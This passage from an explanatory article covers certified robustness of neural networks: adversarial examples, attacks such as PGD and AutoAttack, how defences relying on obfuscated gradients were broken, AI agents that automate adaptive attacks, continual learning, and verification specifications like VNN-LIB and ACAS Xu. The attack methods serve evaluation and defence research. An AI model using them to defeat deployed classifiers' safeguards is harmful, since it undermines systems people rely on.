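# Certified robustness of neural networks: what proofs guarantee, what tests show, and what happens when a model keeps learning

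## Background: classifiers, small perturbations and continued training

Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that a trained neural network keeps its answer, or some other stated property, for every input in a given set. Interest in such proofs grew after 2013, when researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could flip the answers of accurate image classifiers. Testing can find such changes but cannot rule them out. A proof can rule them out, but only for one particular network, and networks rarely stay the same after the proof is done. Companies retrain them, customers adapt them to their own data, and some systems keep learning while people use them.

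### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that turns a list of numbers into a label. The field's standard simple example is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, which gives 784 input numbers, and the label is a digit from 0 to 9.

A neural network processes its input in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, sums the results, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the nonlinear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums plus biases. The last layer usually has no ReLU and produces one number per class, called the class score. The network's answer is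 the class with the highest score.

The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Even a small MNIST network, with two layers of 400 neurons between input and output, has about 478,000 of them. Training starts from random values. An algorithm measures how wrong the scores are on labelled examples (the loss), then works out which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss. It moves them all a small step in those directions and repeats the process thousands of times. When training stops, the parameters no longer change, and the network is an ordinary function that always gives the same scores for the same input.

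Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The margin for a single input is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so it is positive exactly when the network classifies that input correctly.

A network small enough to work through by hand makes this concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). The score of class A is the first neuron's output minus the second's, and the score of class B is always 0.75. For an input that belongs to class A, the margin is therefore

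m(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.75.

At the point (1, 1) the two neurons output 2 and 0, the margin is 1.25, and the answer is correct. At (1, 0) both neurons output 1, the margin is −0.75, and the network answers B.

### Small changes that flip the answer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that an accurate image classifier can give different answers for two pictures that look identical. Starting from a correctly classified image, they used an optimisation routine to look for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output a chosen wrong label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

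Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network got 51% of them right. The harmful changes sit in small pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit, which is one reason to distrust a robustness test that only adds noise. Many of the same images also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data, so the problem was not specific to one training run.

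Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the way small input changes add up in a weighted sum. Suppose an attacker can change each of n inputs by at most ε. The attacker increases the sum most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. If the weights have average size w, the sum rises by ε × w × n, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so with weights of average size 0.01, changes of about 0.03 per value shift the sum by nearly 1.

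"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" hypothesizes that ReLU networks, though not single weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same trick to work. Its fast gradient sign method computes how the loss responds to each input value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step, which takes little computation, made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

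The two papers measured the size of a change differently, and both measures are still standard. Here δ denotes the list of changes to the input values.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, max |δi|. A limit of ε in this norm lets every value move by up to ε at the same time.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared δi. It works like a shared budget: an attacker can spend it on a few values or spread it thinly over all of them.

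Moving the example network's input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) changes it by 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and about 0.14 in the ℓ2 norm, and reduces the margin from 1.25 to 1.05.

The limit ε is the perturbation radius, and papers on images often set it at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Computers store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. One storage step is then 1/255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. For the ℓ2 norm, a common radius is 0.5. A perturbation of that size spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour image changes each by only a little over two steps, but an attacker could instead change a single value by half the full range.

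RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses both radii for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that such thresholds are meant to be small enough that the true label never changes. They also call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. A slight rotation or colour shift can be a large change in either norm while looking harmless to a person.

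Defences have improved a lot, but even the most robust models still lose accuracy under attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the 98 models that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust has a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Its accuracy under attack, the share of test images it still classifies correctly after an attack, is 75.28% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacks therefore add about 18 errors per 100 images. The best undefended classifier reaches a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Larger and newer systems are also vulnerable. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that models which take in both pictures and text can still be attacked, even when the attack is computed only on the part that processes the image.

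### Training on one thing after another

Everything so far concerns a network that has finished training. Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, or on a stream of data whose character changes over time, to add new abilities while keeping the old ones.

A neural network that simply keeps training on whatever data arrives forgets much of what it learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that some researchers in the 1980s hoped the many small parameter changes needed for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier ones, but experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed that even a little training on new data wiped out much of what simple networks had learned. The effect persists in modern deep networks.

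A network forgets the old task because the loss on the new task does not measure performance on the old one, so nothing stops training from changing parameters that the old task depended on. Lack of capacity is not the cause, because the same network can learn both tasks if the training mixes their data.

Mixing in the old data would solve this, but the old data are often unavailable. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, give the example of a model obtained from a service provider or an open market without its training set. van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, cite privacy and limited memory. Even when all the data have been kept, retraining on everything each time takes a lot of computation.

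How much a network forgets depends heavily on what it has to do afterwards. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings and illustrates them with Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on) and trains the network on one pair at a time. In the task-incremental setting, the network is told which pair each image comes from. In the domain-incremental setting, it is not told the pair, but it only has to give the same kind of answer for every pair, such as even or odd. In the class-incremental setting, it has to name the digit, so it must tell apart digits that it never saw in the same round of training.

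The comparison gives the average accuracy over all five pairs at the end of the sequence. Replay here means keeping 100 old images per digit, and joint training means training on all the digits at once.

| Setting | Question at test time | No remedy | Elastic weight consolidation | Replay | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | It is a 0 or a 1: which? | 84.3% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
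| Domain-incremental | Is it even or odd? | 60.1% | 63.0% | 93.8% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is it? | 19.9% | 20.6% | 88.8% | 98.2% |

A network that recognises the last two digits perfectly but no longer recognises the other eight would score 19.9%, as in the bottom row.

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, works by penalising changes to important parameters. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to a set of springs, one tying each parameter to its value at the end of the old task A. While training on a new task B, the algorithm minimises

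L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fi (θi − θ*A,i)²,

where L_B is the loss on the new task, θi is a parameter, θ*A,i is its old value, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The stiffness Fi comes from a quantity called the Fisher information, which estimates how sharply the old task's loss would rise if that parameter moved. Springs of equal stiffness work poorly, because they either hold too loosely or leave no freedom to learn task B. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the experiments on variants of MNIST and again found much less forgetting, at a small cost in learning the new tasks.

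Even so, EWC barely helps in two of the three rows of the table. The 2022 comparison suggests that the worst result occurs because the network never learns to tell 1 from 2. It only preserves its ability to tell 0 from 1 while learning to tell 2 from 3.

EWC has another limit that matters more for robustness, as the example network shows. Suppose (1, 1) were the only training point of the old task. The second hidden neuron outputs 0 there, so the weight on that neuron has no effect on the margin, and EWC would not penalize changes to it. If later training changes that weight from −1 to −10, the margin at (1, 1) is still 1.25. But at the nearby point (1.1, 0.9), where the neuron outputs 0.2, the margin falls from 1.05 to −0.75, so the network now misclassifies that point.

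Replay mixes a sample of old data, or imitations produced by a second model, into the new training data. It is the only strategy that does well in all three settings. A small sample of old data can be enough, because keeping an ability usually takes less training than acquiring it. However, replay requires either storing old data or training a second model to imitate it well enough, which is hard for complex images.

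Another family of methods leaves the old parameters unchanged and adds new ones. In progressive neural networks, as *An Appraisal of Incremental Learning Methods* describes them, each new task gets its own column of neurons, which can use features from the older columns. Pham and Sun use a similar layout for a network that first learns the digits 0 and 1 and then 2 and 3. They add two outputs and put ten more neurons in each hidden layer, with connections from old neurons to new ones but not from new to old. If the old parameters are also frozen, the scores for 0 and 1 cannot change. The margin can still change, because for an image of a 1, the score for 1 must now exceed the scores for 2 and 3 as well as the score for 0.

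All these remedies reduce forgetting on average over the data tested. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) stresses that none has a formal guarantee, so the network still needs to be checked again after an update.

### Three meanings of "learning after release"

The difficulty of that check depends on who changes the model and when. People use "learning after release" to describe quite different situations.

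The mildest form of continued training is occasional retraining by the developer. In industry this often means training from scratch on old and new data together, so forgetting is hardly an issue. Van de Ven and colleagues describe this in their 2024 chapter as common practice despite the computation it requires. The result is a new fixed network, which the developer can test or prove things about before anyone uses it. A device can follow the same pattern. *Orientation detection for self-calibrating neuromorphic systems* describes training a system, switching learning off for production, and switching it on again if the requirements change.

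Fine-tuning is harder to check when a third party does it. A company takes a finished model and trains it further on its own data set, which is usually much smaller than the original. The company may have neither the original training data nor the means to repeat the original developer's checks, and the developer may never see the result. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite evidence that even well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards built into large general-purpose models by fine-tuning them.

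Updating a model online, while it is in use, gives the least opportunity to check it. The parameters change as data arrive, often with each example used only once, and sometimes on the device itself, where computing power is limited. The model may never stay unchanged long enough to be fully re-examined, so any guarantee has to cover the possible updates before they happen.

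## What a certificate claims and what a passed test claims

Whether a guarantee survives an update depends on what it guaranteed beforehand, while the network was still fixed. Let f be the network, x a test image, y its correct label and ε the perturbation radius. A certificate of robustness is a proof of the statement

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where the double bars stand for the chosen norm. A test runs the network on a finite list of altered images within the same radius. If the test passes, then f(x′) = y for each image on the list, and nothing follows about the images that are not on it. A failed test is more informative. One altered image with a wrong answer disproves the statement for good, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out the resulting asymmetry: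 an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there is none.

The statement above is true exactly when the lowest margin over all allowed inputs is positive. An attack finds an allowed input, whose margin is an upper bound on that minimum, while a verifier computes a provable lower bound. If the verifier's bound is positive, there is a certificate. If the attack's margin is negative, there is a counterexample. Otherwise the question stays open. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses the same pair of bounds for the loss, where the true worst case lies between the loss an attack achieves and the upper bound a verifier proves.

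### Four accuracies in a fixed order

The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. Suppose every image that has a certificate also has the correct answer. Then it is truly robust, provided the verifier makes no false proofs. Every truly robust image survives any attack, because an attack may only use images within the radius and the network answers all of those correctly. And every image that survives an attack is one the network gets right to begin with, since the attacker is free to change nothing. Each group is contained in the next, so

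certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

People want to know a network's true robust accuracy, but computing it is usually infeasible for large networks. Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 images correctly, an attack makes it misclassify 25 of those, and a verifier proves that 40 of the others are robust. The true robust accuracy is between 40% and 70%, because the remaining 30 correctly classified images have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

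Only certified accuracy and true robust accuracy are lower bounds on the network's accuracy under every attack within the radius. Accuracy measured under a particular attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A better attack, or the same attack with more computing time, can lower that bound. Clean accuracy is also an upper bound, but a looser one.

A certified floor can be valid but too low to be of much use. *Certified error rates for neural networks* (de Benito Delgado, 2022) reviews an early bounding method that certified less than 10% of the data on adversarially trained networks (those trained on attacked images), even at a very small radius. A tighter method did better but still left many images undecided. The attack had usually come close to succeeding on those images, with margins near zero, so they may not all be safe.

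The inequality holds only when all four figures use the same images, norm and radius. It describes only the images in the test set, and applying any of the figures to new data requires a separate statistical argument.

### What kind of proof it is

The leftmost inequality depends on the verifier being sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. Soundness alone is easy to get, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove any property it is given. De Palma describes a complete verifier as one that computes the worst-case margins exactly, typically by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. The problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the running time of the known methods grows exponentially with network size. Incomplete verifiers save time by computing only a lower bound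 on the margin. If the true minimum is 0.25 and the verifier can establish only that it is above −0.75, the network is robust but the verifier has to answer "unknown". An attack has the opposite limitation, because any counterexample it finds is genuine but it can never confirm robustness.

Certificates also differ in how certain they are. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) contrasts deterministic certificates with the probabilistic ones from randomized smoothing, a method that adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. The vote shares are estimates, typically from 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per image, so the certificate has a small probability β of being wrong.

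β is the chance that the sampling produced a false certificate, not the share of bad inputs within the radius. A correct certificate covers every input within the radius. If β is 0.1% for each image, a batch of 1,000 certificates contains at most one false one on average. The certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound only up to that error.

All these certificates are local, meaning that each covers only the surroundings of one input. A certified accuracy of 60% on 10,000 test images consists of 6,000 local statements, none of which need cover a new image that a user uploads. Global robustness would require a stable answer around every possible input, which is possible only for a classifier that always gives the same answer. Any other classifier has a boundary, with inputs on either side that are arbitrarily close together. The example network answers A at (1, 0.376) and B at (1, 0.374).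 Useful global statements therefore take a different form, such as a limit on how fast the scores can change anywhere. Delattre and Cao show how such a limit, combined with the margin at an input, gives a local certificate there.

### One hundred passed tests and one failure

The example network shows how much a passed test can differ from a proof. The point (1, 1) belongs to class A. For a radius of 0.63 in the ℓ∞ norm, the allowed inputs form a square around this point, with x1 and x2 each ranging from 0.37 to 1.63.

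Where x1 is larger than x2, both hidden neurons are active and the margin simplifies:

m = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) − 0.75 = 2·x2 − 0.75.

This is negative when x2 is below 0.375. The square reaches down to 0.37, so the network gives wrong answers in a strip 0.005 high along the square's bottom edge. Where x1 is smaller than x2, the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.75, which adds a tiny triangle of wrong answers in the corner. The network is therefore not robust at this radius, though it would be at any radius below 0.625.

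The bad region has an area of about 0.0063 and the whole square 1.5876, so the network misclassifies about 0.4% of the allowed inputs. A random test point misses the strip with probability 0.996, and 100 independent points all miss it with probability

0.996^100 ≈ 0.67.

A tester who tries 100 random inputs will therefore see all of them pass two times in three, even though the network does not have the property. The passes do support the weaker claim that less than 3% of the square is bad, because if 3% or more were bad, 100 passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. But a small bad share does not protect the network from an attacker, who does not pick inputs at random.

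A few thousand random points would almost certainly hit the strip when there are two inputs, but random testing is hopeless when there are thousands. In the earlier example of a weighted sum of 3,072 values, coordinated changes of 8/255 shift the sum by 0.96. Independent random changes mostly cancel, so they typically shift it by 0.01. A random draw would have to land 48 standard deviations from the mean to produce even half the attacker's shift.

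### How an attack searches

Attacks do better than random tests because they follow the gradient, the list of slopes that tells how the loss responds to each input value. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write one step of it as

x_(i+1) = Proj(x_i + α·g),

where α is the step size and g is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For the ℓ∞ norm, the procedure is as follows:

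1. Start from a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every input value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has left its allowed range, set it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, often for hundreds of steps, and check whether the network's answer has changed.

The fast gradient sign method is the special case of one step of size ε from the original image.

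Suppose PGD starts at (1.2, 0.9) in the example, with a step size of 0.25 and the negative margin as its loss. The margin there depends only on x2, so the attack lowers x2 to 0.65 and then to 0.4, and the margin falls from 1.05 to 0.55 to 0.05. The third step would take x2 to 0.15, outside the square, so the projection sets it to 0.37. The margin there is −0.01, so the attack has found the failure. A single full-size step from (1, 1) also succeeds. It ends at (0.37, 0.37) or (1, 0.37), depending on which slope the software assigns to a ReLU at exactly zero, and the margin is −0.01 at both points.

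PGD relies on gradients, though, and can miss failures when they give it no direction to follow. Suppose someone tries to defend the example network by rounding the score of class A to two decimal places. The score is now flat nearly everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started and reports no failure. The network still gives the wrong answer at (1, 0.37), because rounding removed the gradient but barely changed the score.

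Something similar happens by accident in real networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 model whose class scores were so far apart that the usual loss, cross-entropy, had a computed gradient of zero for almost every pixel value. PGD was ineffective against it. When they divided all the scores by a constant, which cannot change the highest-scoring class, PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. They also found that PGD's fixed step size is a weakness because the loss levels off after a few iterations, so a report that an attack ran for 1,000 steps may be very weak evidence of robustness.

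Their remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

- The first is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far.
- The second uses the same search with a different loss, the negative margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged.
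- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It queries the network up to 5,000 times and keeps changes that help.

AutoAttack counts an image as surviving only if all four of its attacks fail. With the same search method, switching the loss from cross-entropy to the rescaled margin lowered the average measured accuracy over 43 defended models from 54.00% to 48.53%. Croce and Hein ran the full ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

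An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. The only restriction is the agreed limit on changes to the input. Against the rounding defence above, an adaptive attacker would compute gradients as if the rounding were not there.

### The record of broken defences

A defence that passes tests against known attacks can still fail against new ones. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The defences were all claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the network's parameters, but none had a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the study's term for gradients that are missing, random or numerically unusable. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

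The original tests missed this because they relied on gradients that the defences had made unreliable. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had considered a stronger attack, which averages over the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and cut accuracy from the reported 32.8% to zero. Another defence encoded pixel values in discrete steps. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but their attack on it cut this to 30%. Adversarial training alone reached about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

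The study also listed warning signs. Something is probably wrong with a test if one-step attacks beat many-step attacks, if attacks without access to the gradient beat attacks with it, or if a larger radius does not lead to more successes. An attack with no limit on the changes should always succeed, and a random search over 100,000 or more points should not find failures that the gradient attack missed. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that, for defences that inject random noise, a clean result on this checklist does not prove that the gradients are sound, although researchers soon began to treat it as proof.

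Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated every one using only known techniques. Most of the thirteen gave no improvement over an undefended or standard baseline. The usual mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

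One of the thirteen defences replaced the ReLU with a function that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny input changes then make the scores jump, and the gradient at a point is informative only very close to it. The original paper tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and no repetitions, and reported 50.0% accuracy for the version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each position and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%. Another defence applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs, which mathematically equals y. This step made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing it was enough to break the defence.

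The evidence for these defences failed, but the studies do not show that the ideas behind them were worthless, and Tramèr and colleagues explicitly avoid that conclusion. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over 30 peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number at over 50.

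### How reliable attack tests are now

AutoAttack is still the standard tool behind RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), and public rankings have made results easier to compare. These rankings are reliable partly because they leave out defences that are hard to test. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* describes them as excluding defences with random or non-differentiable parts, features that had misled earlier tests.

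For conventional networks, the remaining error seems to be small. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves computing time by dropping FAB from the ensemble and cutting the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on the public leaderboard. This error makes the networks look more robust than they are, as the inequality implies for any weakened attack. The term "robust accuracy" is less dependable outside papers that follow the standard protocol. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses it to mean accuracy under PGD with a fixed step size, and notes that the figure is sensitive to the attack's settings. To interpret a reported robust accuracy, readers need to know which attack produced it.

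Even a well-chosen attack can be badly implemented. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each the same budget of queries. They scored each attack by how close it came, over a range of radii, to the best result achieved by any of the attacks. The self-adjusting version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A company using the weaker library would get a much higher robustness figure for the same network. A score of 100% would mean only that an attack matched the best one known, so even this benchmark cannot establish a lower bound on a network's robustness.

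AI systems have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 could not be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the paper and code for 75 defence implementations and asked them to produce images that defeat each one. Of the 75 implementations, 51 came from real research projects and 24 from a self-study course with clean, simple code. In the first version, the best agent on the research code succeeded 21% of the time. In the final version, the agents together broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the course exercises.

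Those results come from models that are more than a year old. Published attacks had also already broken some of the defences and could have been in the models' training data, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much. More recently, *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues) used an AI coding agent to develop new attack algorithms against language models, and these outperformed all the existing ones in its comparison. If attacks that once took an expert weeks become quick to develop, earlier measurements of accuracy under attack will become less trustworthy. A valid certificate does not have this problem, because it covers every attack within its radius, including those that nobody has invented yet.

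### Three hard cases for the definitions

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "cat" is perfectly robust at any radius, because no perturbation can change its answer. With ten equally common classes, all four of its accuracies in the inequality equal 10%. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the network also classifies correctly, and a robustness figure means little without an accuracy figure. Similarly, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that a language model that refuses every request is safe but useless.

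A certificate can also hold for a wrong answer. The example network classifies (1, 0) as B. Within a radius of 0.3, x2 never exceeds 0.3, so the margin for class A never rises above −0.15 and the answer is B throughout. A verifier can correctly prove that this answer is stable even if the input belongs to class A. In use, nobody knows the true label of a new input, so a verifier can establish only that the answer is stable.

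Attackers can exploit this. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions the Shadow Attack, which targets certified defences. It changes an image by more than the certified radius, in ways that look harmless to people, so that the network gives a wrong answer that is also certified. The proofs still hold, but a user who takes "certified" to mean "correct" is misled.

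In the last case, the correct label changes within the tested radius, so the network should not be robust there. Some handwritten digits are so close to the line between a 4 and a 9 that changing a few pixels turns one into the other. Suppose that in the example the true rule also assigns inputs with x2 below 0.375 to class B. Then the "failure" at radius 0.63 is the correct answer. The attack found a real counterexample to the stated property, and a verifier should not be able to prove that property, but the network made no mistake. Training the network until it passed would introduce an error. Robustness is desirable only if the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest input with a different true label, and that distance cannot be calculated from the network alone.

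## Choosing the property and its thresholds

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, which somebody has to choose. Researchers call this statement a specification and write it as a precondition, which describes a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which is a condition on the outputs. A network satisfies the specification if every input in the set leads to outputs that meet the postcondition. For the example network, the precondition could be that x1 and x2 both lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the postcondition could be that class A has the higher score.

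Pham and Sun write three kinds of property in this form. A reachability property gives numerical ranges for the inputs and a constraint that the outputs must meet. A robustness property requires every input near one sample to receive that sample's label. A fairness property requires the same answer for any two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature, such as gender, but doesn't specify which answer is correct.

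### The VNN-LIB format

Most verifiers read specifications in a shared format called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so it contains the precondition and the opposite of the postcondition. In version 2.0 of the format, the main part of the query for the example network is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.5))
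(assert (<= X[0] 1.5))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.5))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.5))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

Y[0] is the score of class A and Y[1] the score of class B. The property holds if no input meets all five assertions. Here the lowest margin in the square is 0.25, so a complete verifier would report that the query has no solution.

VNN-LIB 1.0 could describe only one network with one input array and one output array, but the fairness property needs the same network twice, once for each member of the pair. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that users worked around this by merging the copies into one larger model. They therefore verified a different model from the one they deployed, and the verifier could not reuse its results for one copy on the other.

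Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs per network, and conditions on hidden layers. A query can declare that two networks are equal, or that they have the same structure but different weights. The second option lets a user write a query about whether a network and its retrained copy ever disagree within a given region.

The new version also requires users to specify the kind of numbers a query uses. Computers run networks in rounded arithmetic, while many verifiers treat the numbers as exact reals, so a proof may not hold for the running program. By writing "real" in the query above, the user allows the verifier to use exact numbers and accepts that risk. Version 1.0 had no way to specify this choice and did not formally define what a query meant.

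Roy and colleagues describe the arithmetic operations as unchanged from version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list linear arithmetic among the things version 1.0 could not express. Version 1.0 had no official grammar, so different tools accepted different files, which may explain the disagreement. VNN-LIB has no sine or cosine functions. One competition benchmark needs them to check power-grid predictions against physical limits, so its designers built the calculation into the network.

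### A property taken from the system's purpose

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, originally based on a lookup table of over 2 GB. To save memory, developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

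Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks and tried to prove them. Property 3 concerns an intruder directly ahead and approaching. Its precondition in physical units is:

| Quantity | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to own heading | at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly head-on |
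| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the lowest score, so the property means that it never issues "clear of conflict" in this situation. Katz and colleagues proved this property for all 42 networks they checked. They left out the three networks for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation would last at least another 60 seconds.

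A property's guarantee depends on whether the network's choice is the advisory with the highest or the lowest score. Pham and Sun state property 3 in rescaled units and treat the highest score as the choice, so their postcondition is that the first advisory, "clear of conflict", never has the highest score. That is right for networks trained on that convention. In the original networks, the lowest score is the choice, so the same postcondition would mean only that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option, and the system could still give a false all-clear.

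Even with the right sign, the property covers less than its description suggests. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder approaching at the mirror-image angle, with a heading of about −3.12, is outside the precondition. The two aircraft also approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by 3° per second, which moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) give the standard definition of a near mid-air collision as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Proving Property 3 therefore rules out an absurd answer but does not show that the aircraft will miss each other.

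A sensible-looking specification can also be wrong. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample to property 8 exposed a real inconsistency with the lookup table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The verifier reports a counterexample in both cases, so only someone who knows the application can tell whether to change the network or the specification.

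### Images, sentences and camera movements

Specifying image robustness takes much less expert knowledge. The precondition is the ε-ball, meaning all inputs within distance ε of a labelled image, and the postcondition is that the correct class keeps the highest score. A short program can turn a data set and a radius into thousands of such specifications. This helps explain why the field uses them so widely, but they include nothing about what the classifier is for.

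Distance between pixel values has no direct equivalent for text. The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, therefore builds its preconditions from paraphrases. One of its data sets concerns people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical questions to chatbots. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take a sentence from the class that the network must recognise.
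2. Generate variants that should keep the meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. Convert every variant into a list of 30 numbers, its embedding.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.
5. Require a small network to assign every point in the box to the sentence's class.

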